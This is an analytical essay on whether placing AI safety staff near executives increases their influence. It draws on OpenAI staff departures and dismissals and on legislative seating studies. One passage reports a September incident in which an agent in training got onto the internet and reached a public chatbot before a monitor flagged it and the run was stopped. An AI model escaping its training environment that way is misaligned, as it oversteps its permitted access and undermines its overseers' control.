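| Ilya Sutskever | Co-leader of Superalignment | May 2024 | A personally meaningful project |
| Jan Leike | Co-leader of Superalignment | May 2024 | Safety had come second to products |
| Miles Brundage | Leader of AGI Readiness | October 2024 | More freedom to research and publish |
| Joshua Achiam | Chief futurist | July 2026 | Could work on AI safety outside a leading developer |
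| Johannes Heidecke | Head of safety systems | July 2026 | Not known |
| Sandhini Agarwal | Former leader of safety teams | July 2026 | Not known |
| Chloé Bakalar | Head of ethics | August 2026 | Not known |
| David Robinson | Leader on safety reports | October 2026 | Too little care at too fast a pace |

Achiam also said he had been considering his decision for some time, according to Expansión's *La directora de ética de OpenAI se va* (2026), so the July merger may have had little to do with it. Leike resigned from a separate team before OpenAI dissolved it. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, Robinson complained about "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening safeguards as problems appear. He had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches, most of them before the merger. OpenAI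 answered that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down.

The people who criticised OpenAI most openly when they left blamed its priorities and its speed. If they are right, changing who safety staff report to may not help much, whether it brings them closer to senior executives or moves them further away.

Heavy turnover could still reflect something that departing staff did not mention. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher, told Fortune (2024) that nearly half of the staff who worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence had left by August 2024. OpenAI said it was proud of its safety record. Linking the departures to the treatment of safety would require comparing them with departures elsewhere in the company. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI also lost its chief revenue officer and its former chief operating officer, and a source told Axios that these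 exits were an overdue removal of underperforming leaders. Fidji Simo, who ran its applications business, left full-time work because of her health.

### Glaese's two jobs and the changes after September

The critics' best evidence may be a dispute over how much access METR should get when it investigated the Hugging Face attack. Glaese wanted to make sure that outsiders could not see OpenAI's intellectual property, the company told the Wall Street Journal. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, said he had warned colleagues that METR would get too little access (full report in the Hindustan Times, *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*). An executive responsible for both safety and research has to weigh a thorough investigation against keeping her own researchers' designs secret. A separate head of safety would also have had to protect trade secrets, but might have argued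 harder for access and left someone else to protect the secrets. OpenAI eventually allowed a limited inquiry and assigned Korbak to work on it.

Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang were the three researchers OpenAI dismissed that autumn. The company cited its rules on sensitive information and said it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns. They denied sharing confidential information with outsiders and said they never received a written explanation of what they were accused of mishandling. Korbak and Balesni said the company's leaders had cited their use of disappearing messages on Signal, a private messaging app. Wang said the company told her she was dismissed for repeatedly opening an executive's e-mail. She called this a mistake and said she had reported it at once.

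Balesni evidently had access to powerful people before he lost his job. He had posted a proposal about keeping models' reasoning readable in a channel that included the chief scientist, Pachocki, and he said he had discussed a later proposal with a board member and a senior executive. Korbak now says former colleagues are afraid both to raise safety concerns and to talk to outsiders. This account is second-hand and comes from someone in a dispute with the company, but if it is true, the dismissals may have done more to silence staff than the merger did.

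OpenAI also brought back Madry in October, giving it a second senior advocate for safety. Madry wrote that he had left because he thought the most important task was to make AI more useful to people, but that progress had since entered a different phase in which safety had to become a central priority. Infobae reported that Pachocki had asked him to come back and work on how the pace of progress should affect the company's strategy. Madry might reinforce Jain's warnings, or the two might give different advice and executives might choose the advice they prefer.

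In November, OpenAI announced that it now requires stronger evidence of a model's good behaviour throughout training, and that its new requirements slow releases. They include safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This sounds much like the earlier role that Chen promised. But OpenAI dates the tighter requirements from the Hugging Face attack, so it might have introduced them regardless of who Jain reported to.

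### The internal records that would settle the question

OpenAI could answer most of this from its own files, perhaps by showing them to an auditor.

| Record | What it would help to establish | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Dates of each serious finding and of the decision on it | Whether warnings now get faster answers | Models also come out faster |
| Launches that executives delayed, limited or cancelled after a safety recommendation | How often the team changes decisions | Staff may recommend only what they expect to win |
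| Drafts of test reports and recommendations | Whether managers soften findings | Some edits correct errors |
| Date when safety staff joined each training run | Whether their role really starts earlier | Attending meetings is not the same as being heard |
| Pay, promotion and computing power after an unwelcome finding | Whether candour has a price | Small numbers and many other causes |

The files on GPT-6.1 Astra would be especially useful. If Jain's team recommended against release on 15 September and executives agreed the same day, the training incident of 20 September can't have caused their decision. If executives agreed only after the bad publicity at the end of the month, outside pressure would look more important.

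OpenAI's reaction time is public for at least one incident. On 20 September, an agent in training got onto the internet and reached a public chatbot. An automated monitor raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint. A tester with an ambiguous result about a nearly finished product would probably wait much longer for a response. The effect of such delays also depends on the time between releases. If a decision used to take 10 days when models came out every 60 days, and now takes 6 days when they come out every 30, it is faster but takes up 20% of the cycle instead of 17%.

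A comparison of warnings before and after July would still not separate the effects of the merger from those of the attack. Glaese's alignment staff could help separate them, because both groups lived through the attack but the alignment staff apparently already worked for her, so only the safety systems staff got a new line of managers. Suppose the share of warnings that changed a decision rose from 30% to 60% for the safety systems staff and from 40% to 60% for the alignment staff. The attack and other company-wide events might account for the alignment staff's 20-point rise, which would leave 10 points of the safety systems staff's 30-point rise attributable to the merger. This assumes that both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, and that Glaese's larger job did not change how she treated the alignment staff.

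The outside assessors who arrived in November may not see these files, because Apollo is assessing OpenAI's models, not its managers. Under terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo verifies it independently. If a tester told Apollo that her manager had talked her out of raising a warning, readers might learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

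## What evidence from government can and cannot show

OpenAI's reorganisations can't show how much closeness to executives matters, but government offers some evidence. Many people assume that advisers with offices near the president have more power than advisers in another building. If they are right, a safety team should gain power by moving next to the chief executive. White House reporters have described who sits where and who gets to see the president, but researchers have found better evidence in legislatures, a few of which have drawn lots for seats or offices.

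### Offices near the Oval Office

The US president works in the Oval Office, in the West Wing of the White House. The West Wing has room for only some of the president's advisers, and many others work next door in the Eisenhower Executive Office Building. In April 2025, three months into Donald Trump's second term, *Who is closest to Trump?* (Treene, Robinson and colleagues, CNN) reported that nearly all the officials on the first floor of the West Wing, and many on the second, had "walk-in" privileges, which let them enter the Oval Office without an appointment.

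Location was therefore a fair guide to access, with exceptions in both directions. Two aides in the center of the West Wing, Robert Gabriel and Beau Harrison, had no walk-in privileges. Elon Musk, who was leading Trump's campaign to cut federal spending, had them even though his office was in the building next door. Steve Witkoff, who negotiated for Trump over the wars in Gaza and Ukraine, worked in the basement but often met him in the Oval Office. Stephen Miller, one of the most influential advisers, chose to stay upstairs in the office he had used during Trump's first term.

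CBS News' *Here's the West Wing seating chart* added that closeness might matter less in Trump's second term because he kept in touch by phone with the people whose views he valued most. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had no West Wing office, and some of Trump's advisers had no government job.

Margo Martin, a communications adviser, had the desk nearest to Trump's, in the room outside the Oval Office that she shared with three other aides. Trump often shouted to them from his desk, and one typed his social media posts as he dictated. They had more contact with him than almost anyone, but much of it seems to have concerned tasks he had set. A safety tester who sat outside a chief executive's door could likewise spend the day answering the executive's questions without ever raising a topic of their own.

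Good offices and influence also go together because presidents give the offices to people they already trust. Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law, used the office beside the president's private dining room in Trump's first term. Joe Biden's adviser Mike Donilon used it next, followed by Dan Scavino, one of Trump's longest-serving aides. All three already had their president's trust. A good office also doesn't protect an adviser who loses that trust. Steve Bannon worked next to Kushner in 2017 but lasted seven months as chief strategist.

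### Who controls the president's door

Advisers who sit near the president still depend on whoever manages his time, and that person can cut their access without moving their desks. In the summer of 1994, Bill Clinton replaced his chief of staff, Thomas McLarty, with his budget director, Leon Panetta. Until then Clinton had let many advisers into Oval Office meetings, and he later recalled three or four meetings a day that lasted for hours. Panetta ended these open-ended sessions (Villalobos, Vaughn and Cohen 2014, in *Public Management in Political Institutions*).

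Open access to an executive gives each adviser less time when more people have it. Suppose an executive has ten hours a week for advisers. If 20 people share that time, each gets half an hour on average. If a chief of staff admits only five, each gets two hours. A safety team would gain from this restriction only if it were among the five; otherwise it would lose its half-hour. Whoever manages the chief executive's schedule may therefore affect the team's access more than whoever decides where the team sits.

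Villalobos and colleagues relied on former officials' opinions of how influential each chief of staff had been. Those opinions may partly reflect who looked important, which can depend on who had a good office. The reports about Trump's West Wing have a similar weakness because they record who could enter the room but not which decisions changed as a result.

### Desks in the US Senate

Legislatures are easier to study because they publish who sat where and how each member voted. The US Senate meets in a room of about 16 by 26 metres, with the two main parties on opposite sides of an aisle. *The Micro-Geography of Persuasion* (Cohen and Li, 2026) estimates that close neighbours shifted senators' votes by 11.9 percentage points, so a senator with a 40% chance of supporting a bill might have a 52% chance if she sat among its supporters. Apart from party and state, no characteristic examined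 in the study affected votes more than distance.

The effect disappeared beyond 19.6 feet (about six metres). Close neighbours also made senators more likely to vote with the opposing party, especially on the final vote on a bill. Cohen and Li used software to identify face-to-face conversations in television footage of the chamber, and found that these were associated with changes in the votes that followed. They calculated that random seating would have reversed the outcome of 59 important bills over 30 years.

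These effects are large, but their credibility depends on how senators got their desks. Cohen and Li describe the neighbours as randomly assigned, whereas Liu and Srivastava (2015), in *Pulling Closer and Moving Apart*, report that senators traditionally choose their desks in order of seniority. If allies choose to sit together, they will vote alike whether or not they influence each other. Cohen and Malloy, in *Friends in High Places*, had earlier focused on first-term senators, whose seats they considered close to random, and also found a strong effect. Newcomers who choose last have little control over who sits beside them, though they may end up next to other newcomers who won election in the same political climate.

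Seating also affected whom senators could call on for support. *Geography and Power in an Organizational Forum* (Chown and Liu, 2015) found that between 1979 and 2001, senators were more likely to cosponsor, or formally back, bills from colleagues who sat nearby. According to *Veronica Mars was right*, McGuffin's University of Toronto article about the research, senior senators did not depend on location because the people whose support they needed usually came to them.

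Seniority helped these senators attract support from across the room, but this doesn't show whether their neighbours' opinions influenced them. At an AI developer, working near the executives may matter more for a new tester than for a head of safety whom they all know, and who may lose little by working on another floor. The chief executive is like a senior senator in that people come to him from all over the company, so the safety team next door has to compete with them for his time.

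### When contact pushes opponents apart

Liu and Srivastava followed pairs of senators from 1973 to 2009 to see whether those who moved closer together in the chamber also began to vote more alike. They used each senator's votes to place them on a scale from liberal to conservative, then measured the gap between the two members of each pair. When two senators from the same party moved closer together by one standard deviation, the gap shrank by 10.4% in the next two-year Congress. When senators from opposing parties moved closer, the gap grew by 2.7%.

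The second figure, 2.7%, is small, but senators rarely change their voting much. It is nearly a fifth of the 14.1% by which the gap in the typical cross-party pair changed over the whole period. Serving on committees together had similar effects. Each extra committee two senators shared narrowed the gap by 5.8% if they belonged to the same party and widened it by 1.1% if they did not. These effects appeared only in committees whose members had seldom backed bills from the other party.

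Liu and Srivastava think contact with an opponent reminds senators which side they are on and what that side expects of them. The same could happen at a company where research and safety staff see each other as rival camps, as some experts feared when OpenAI had a separate Superalignment team. A head of product who hears daily objections from safety staff at the next desk might become more certain that they always want to delay. If the two groups have a record of solving problems together, the result for senators of the same party is probably more relevant.

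### Lotteries for seats and offices

Iceland has the only national parliament that assigns seats by lottery. At the start of each session, most members draw balls from a box for their seats, so allies can't arrange to sit together. Ministers, the speaker and the leaders of the parliamentary parties have reserved places. *Legislature Integration and Bipartisanship* (Lowe and Jo, 2025) used the lotteries from 1991 to 2018 to test whether members of different parties voted alike more often when they sat next to each other.

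They did, but only by about half a percentage point across all votes and one point on contested votes. Only the result for contested votes held up in all the main checks. Neighbours who already agree have no vote to change, so the effect understates how often neighbours who disagree persuade each other. Lowe and Jo estimate that a one-point effect is consistent with a 2% chance of influence. If an executive had the same chance of being swayed by a safety tester at the next desk whenever they disagreed, the tester would change the executive's mind on one disputed decision in 50.

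The effect had disappeared by the next session, when the members had new neighbours. This suggests that members were following a neighbour's lead or avoiding friction, because a real change of opinion should have lasted. They also spent little time in their seats, perhaps one or two hours on a voting day and 20 to 30 minutes on other days. The effect was three to five times larger for members in corner seats, who had only one neighbour, but there were too few of them to be sure of the difference. Similarly, a tester who shares a quiet room with an executive may influence him more than a tester who is one of twelve people around his desk.

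Most of the 14 current and former members who answered a survey doubted that neighbours influenced votes at all. A few said someone might point out that a neighbour had pressed the wrong button. If members don't notice an effect this small, executives may not either, so asking executives whether the safety team influences them would be a poor way to find out.

Other researchers have reached different conclusions from the same lotteries. According to Lowe and Jo, *Roll-Call Voting Under Random Seating Assignment* (Darmofal, Finocchiaro and Indridason, 2023) found little sign that votes depended on seating. An effect as small as 2% is easy to miss. In simulations, Lowe and Jo had a 90% chance of detecting it when they compared pairs of members, but only 28% when they looked at how often individual members broke with their party. An earlier analysis by Alessandro Saia found that members surrounded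 by other parties were 30 to 50 percentage points more likely to vote against their leader. Lowe and Jo attribute part of that effect to an error in how he set up the statistics.

The European Parliament seats members alphabetically within their party groups, so chance largely determines who sits together there too. Harmon, Fisman and Kamenica found that two members of the same party were 7% less likely to vote differently if they sat side by side (Chicago Booth, *Does Where Politicians Sit Affect How They Vote?*). This is a difference of only about 0.6 percentage points, because members of the same party rarely disagree. Unlike in Iceland, the effect persisted after members stopped sitting together.

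Studies of office proximity have produced mixed results. In 2012, Rogowski and Sinclair reported that they had detected no effect from having nearby offices in the US House of Representatives, where a lottery affects which offices members get. Their estimates were too imprecise to exclude an effect as small as the one found in Iceland. In a 2019 study of an American state legislature whose members share office suites, Adam Zelizer randomly chose which legislators received a technical briefing on a bill. Legislators who attended the briefing were more likely to cosponsor the bill, and the increase was nearly as large for those whose officemate had attended.

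Of these studies, Zelizer's experiment most resembles a safety team's work, because it tracked how technical information given to one person affected another. It suggests that a team could reach an executive by briefing someone who shares the executive's office. But the officemates had an existing relationship, and Zelizer did not assign offices at random. The effect may depend on trust between colleagues and might not occur between strangers at adjacent desks.

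### Why the results differ

The Senate estimate is at least ten times as large as the Icelandic one, but they measure different things. Lowe and Jo compared how often two particular neighbours agreed, while Cohen and Li estimated how much senators' closest peers influenced their votes. Neighbours in Iceland also have little room to influence each other, since members openly went against their party leader on only about 0.5% of votes. The Senate estimate could also be too high if senators who already agreed managed to sit together. Iceland's seating lottery makes its estimate more trustworthy, but American senators have more freedom to change their minds, so the true effect may well be larger in the Senate than in Iceland.

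The findings on opponents also conflict. In Iceland, opponents moved slightly closer together, and Cohen and Li found that near neighbours made senators more willing to cross party lines, but Liu and Srivastava found that opponents moved apart. Timing could explain some of this, since a senator might do a neighbour a favour on one bill and still vote less like him over the next two years.

Trust between the parties probably matters too. Iceland's cross-party effect was much stronger before the 2009–10 session, by which time the financial crisis had broken down much of the agreement between parties. Lowe and Jo could not detect the effect afterwards. This fits Liu and Srivastava's view that contact drives people apart when they are already divided. It is harder to reconcile with Cohen and Li's finding that senators crossed party lines, because the Senate became more polarised over much of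 the 30 years they studied.

The European neighbours belonged to the same party, which may be why their effect lasted and Iceland's did not. People may be convinced by a friend's argument but go along with an opponent only while he is watching.

### How a company differs from a parliament

Legislators are formally equals, so a senator who annoys the colleague at the next desk may lose his support for a bill, but not her job or pay. A tester who disagrees with a nearby chief executive risks being dismissed or having their pay cut. The studies of legislatures therefore leave out the fear that keeps many employees quiet around powerful people, and probably overstate how freely a tester would argue.

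Votes are public, so a member has a reason to stay on good terms with a neighbour by voting the same way. Safety findings are often secret, and a tester who warned about a risk may not see an executive's decision to accept it, so the executive would feel less of this pressure to agree.

Secrecy does not stop nearby people from sharing information, though. In *Location, Location, Location*, Christensen, Jin and colleagues examined senators' share trades from April 2012 to the end of 2018. Two senators of the same party were more likely to trade in the same industry within five trading days of each other if they sat close together. This pattern disappeared when either senator was away campaigning for re-election, and it was not linked to recent public news. The researchers conclude that neighbours were passing on private information from their work in Congress, though they could not observe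 what anyone said.

The pattern was stronger when the less powerful senator traded first, which suggests that information was travelling upwards. That is encouraging for junior testers who want to warn an executive. But people might be much less eager to pass on a warning than a share tip, because a tip can make the recipient money and win the giver a favour, while a warning that delays a launch costs the recipient money.

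Presidents give desirable offices to advisers they already favour, so those advisers' power is weak evidence about the effect of the offices themselves. Facebook similarly seems to have chosen which teams sat near Zuckerberg according to its priorities. Seating lotteries avoid this problem because they assign seats at random.

Some officials also have legal protection that company staff lack. California law protects some AI safety staff, but not in every argument with an executive. Senators serve six-year terms, and only a two-thirds vote of the Senate can expel one. White House advisers are more like employees of an AI company, because the president can dismiss them at any time. They may have access only because they never disagree. Treene and colleagues reported that Trump's second-term team was far less likely to push back on his main policy decisions than his first-term team was.

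The most serious difference may be in what counts as success. Political advisers mostly argue for policies, and the studies of voting measure whether two people end up agreeing, but safety staff also have to report unwelcome facts. If a tester and a head of product agree more often after they start sharing an office, the head of product may have accepted the tester's warnings, or the tester may have stopped giving them. The Icelandic data can't show which neighbour gave way. This hardly matters to a legislature that wants more cooperation, but a safety team gains influence in the first case and loses independence in the second, as the NASA safety staff did when they went along with the analysis of Columbia's damaged wing.

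Companies also answer to investors and compete with rivals. A chief executive might believe a safety report and still launch because a competitor is about to release a similar model. Politicians face outside pressure too, from voters, donors and their parties, and the evidence from Iceland suggests that such pressure can limit a neighbour's influence. Party leaders there had settled almost every vote in advance, so the person in the next seat could change very little. If competition settles a launch date in the same way, moving the safety team's desks closer to executives will rarely change it.

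### What still applies to a safety team

Even with these differences, the legislative studies make it hard to argue that seating has no effect. In chambers that assigned seats by lottery or nearly at random, where politicians sat affected how they voted, though mostly by small amounts. Influence in the Senate was also short-range, ending at about six metres in one study and tapering off beyond ten in another, which fits the evidence from engineers and the Manchester police.

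Being near a leader also seems to help people less when they already have power. A company with one free desk near its chief executive would probably gain more by giving it to a respected but little-known tester than by giving it to a head of safety who can get a meeting whenever she asks.
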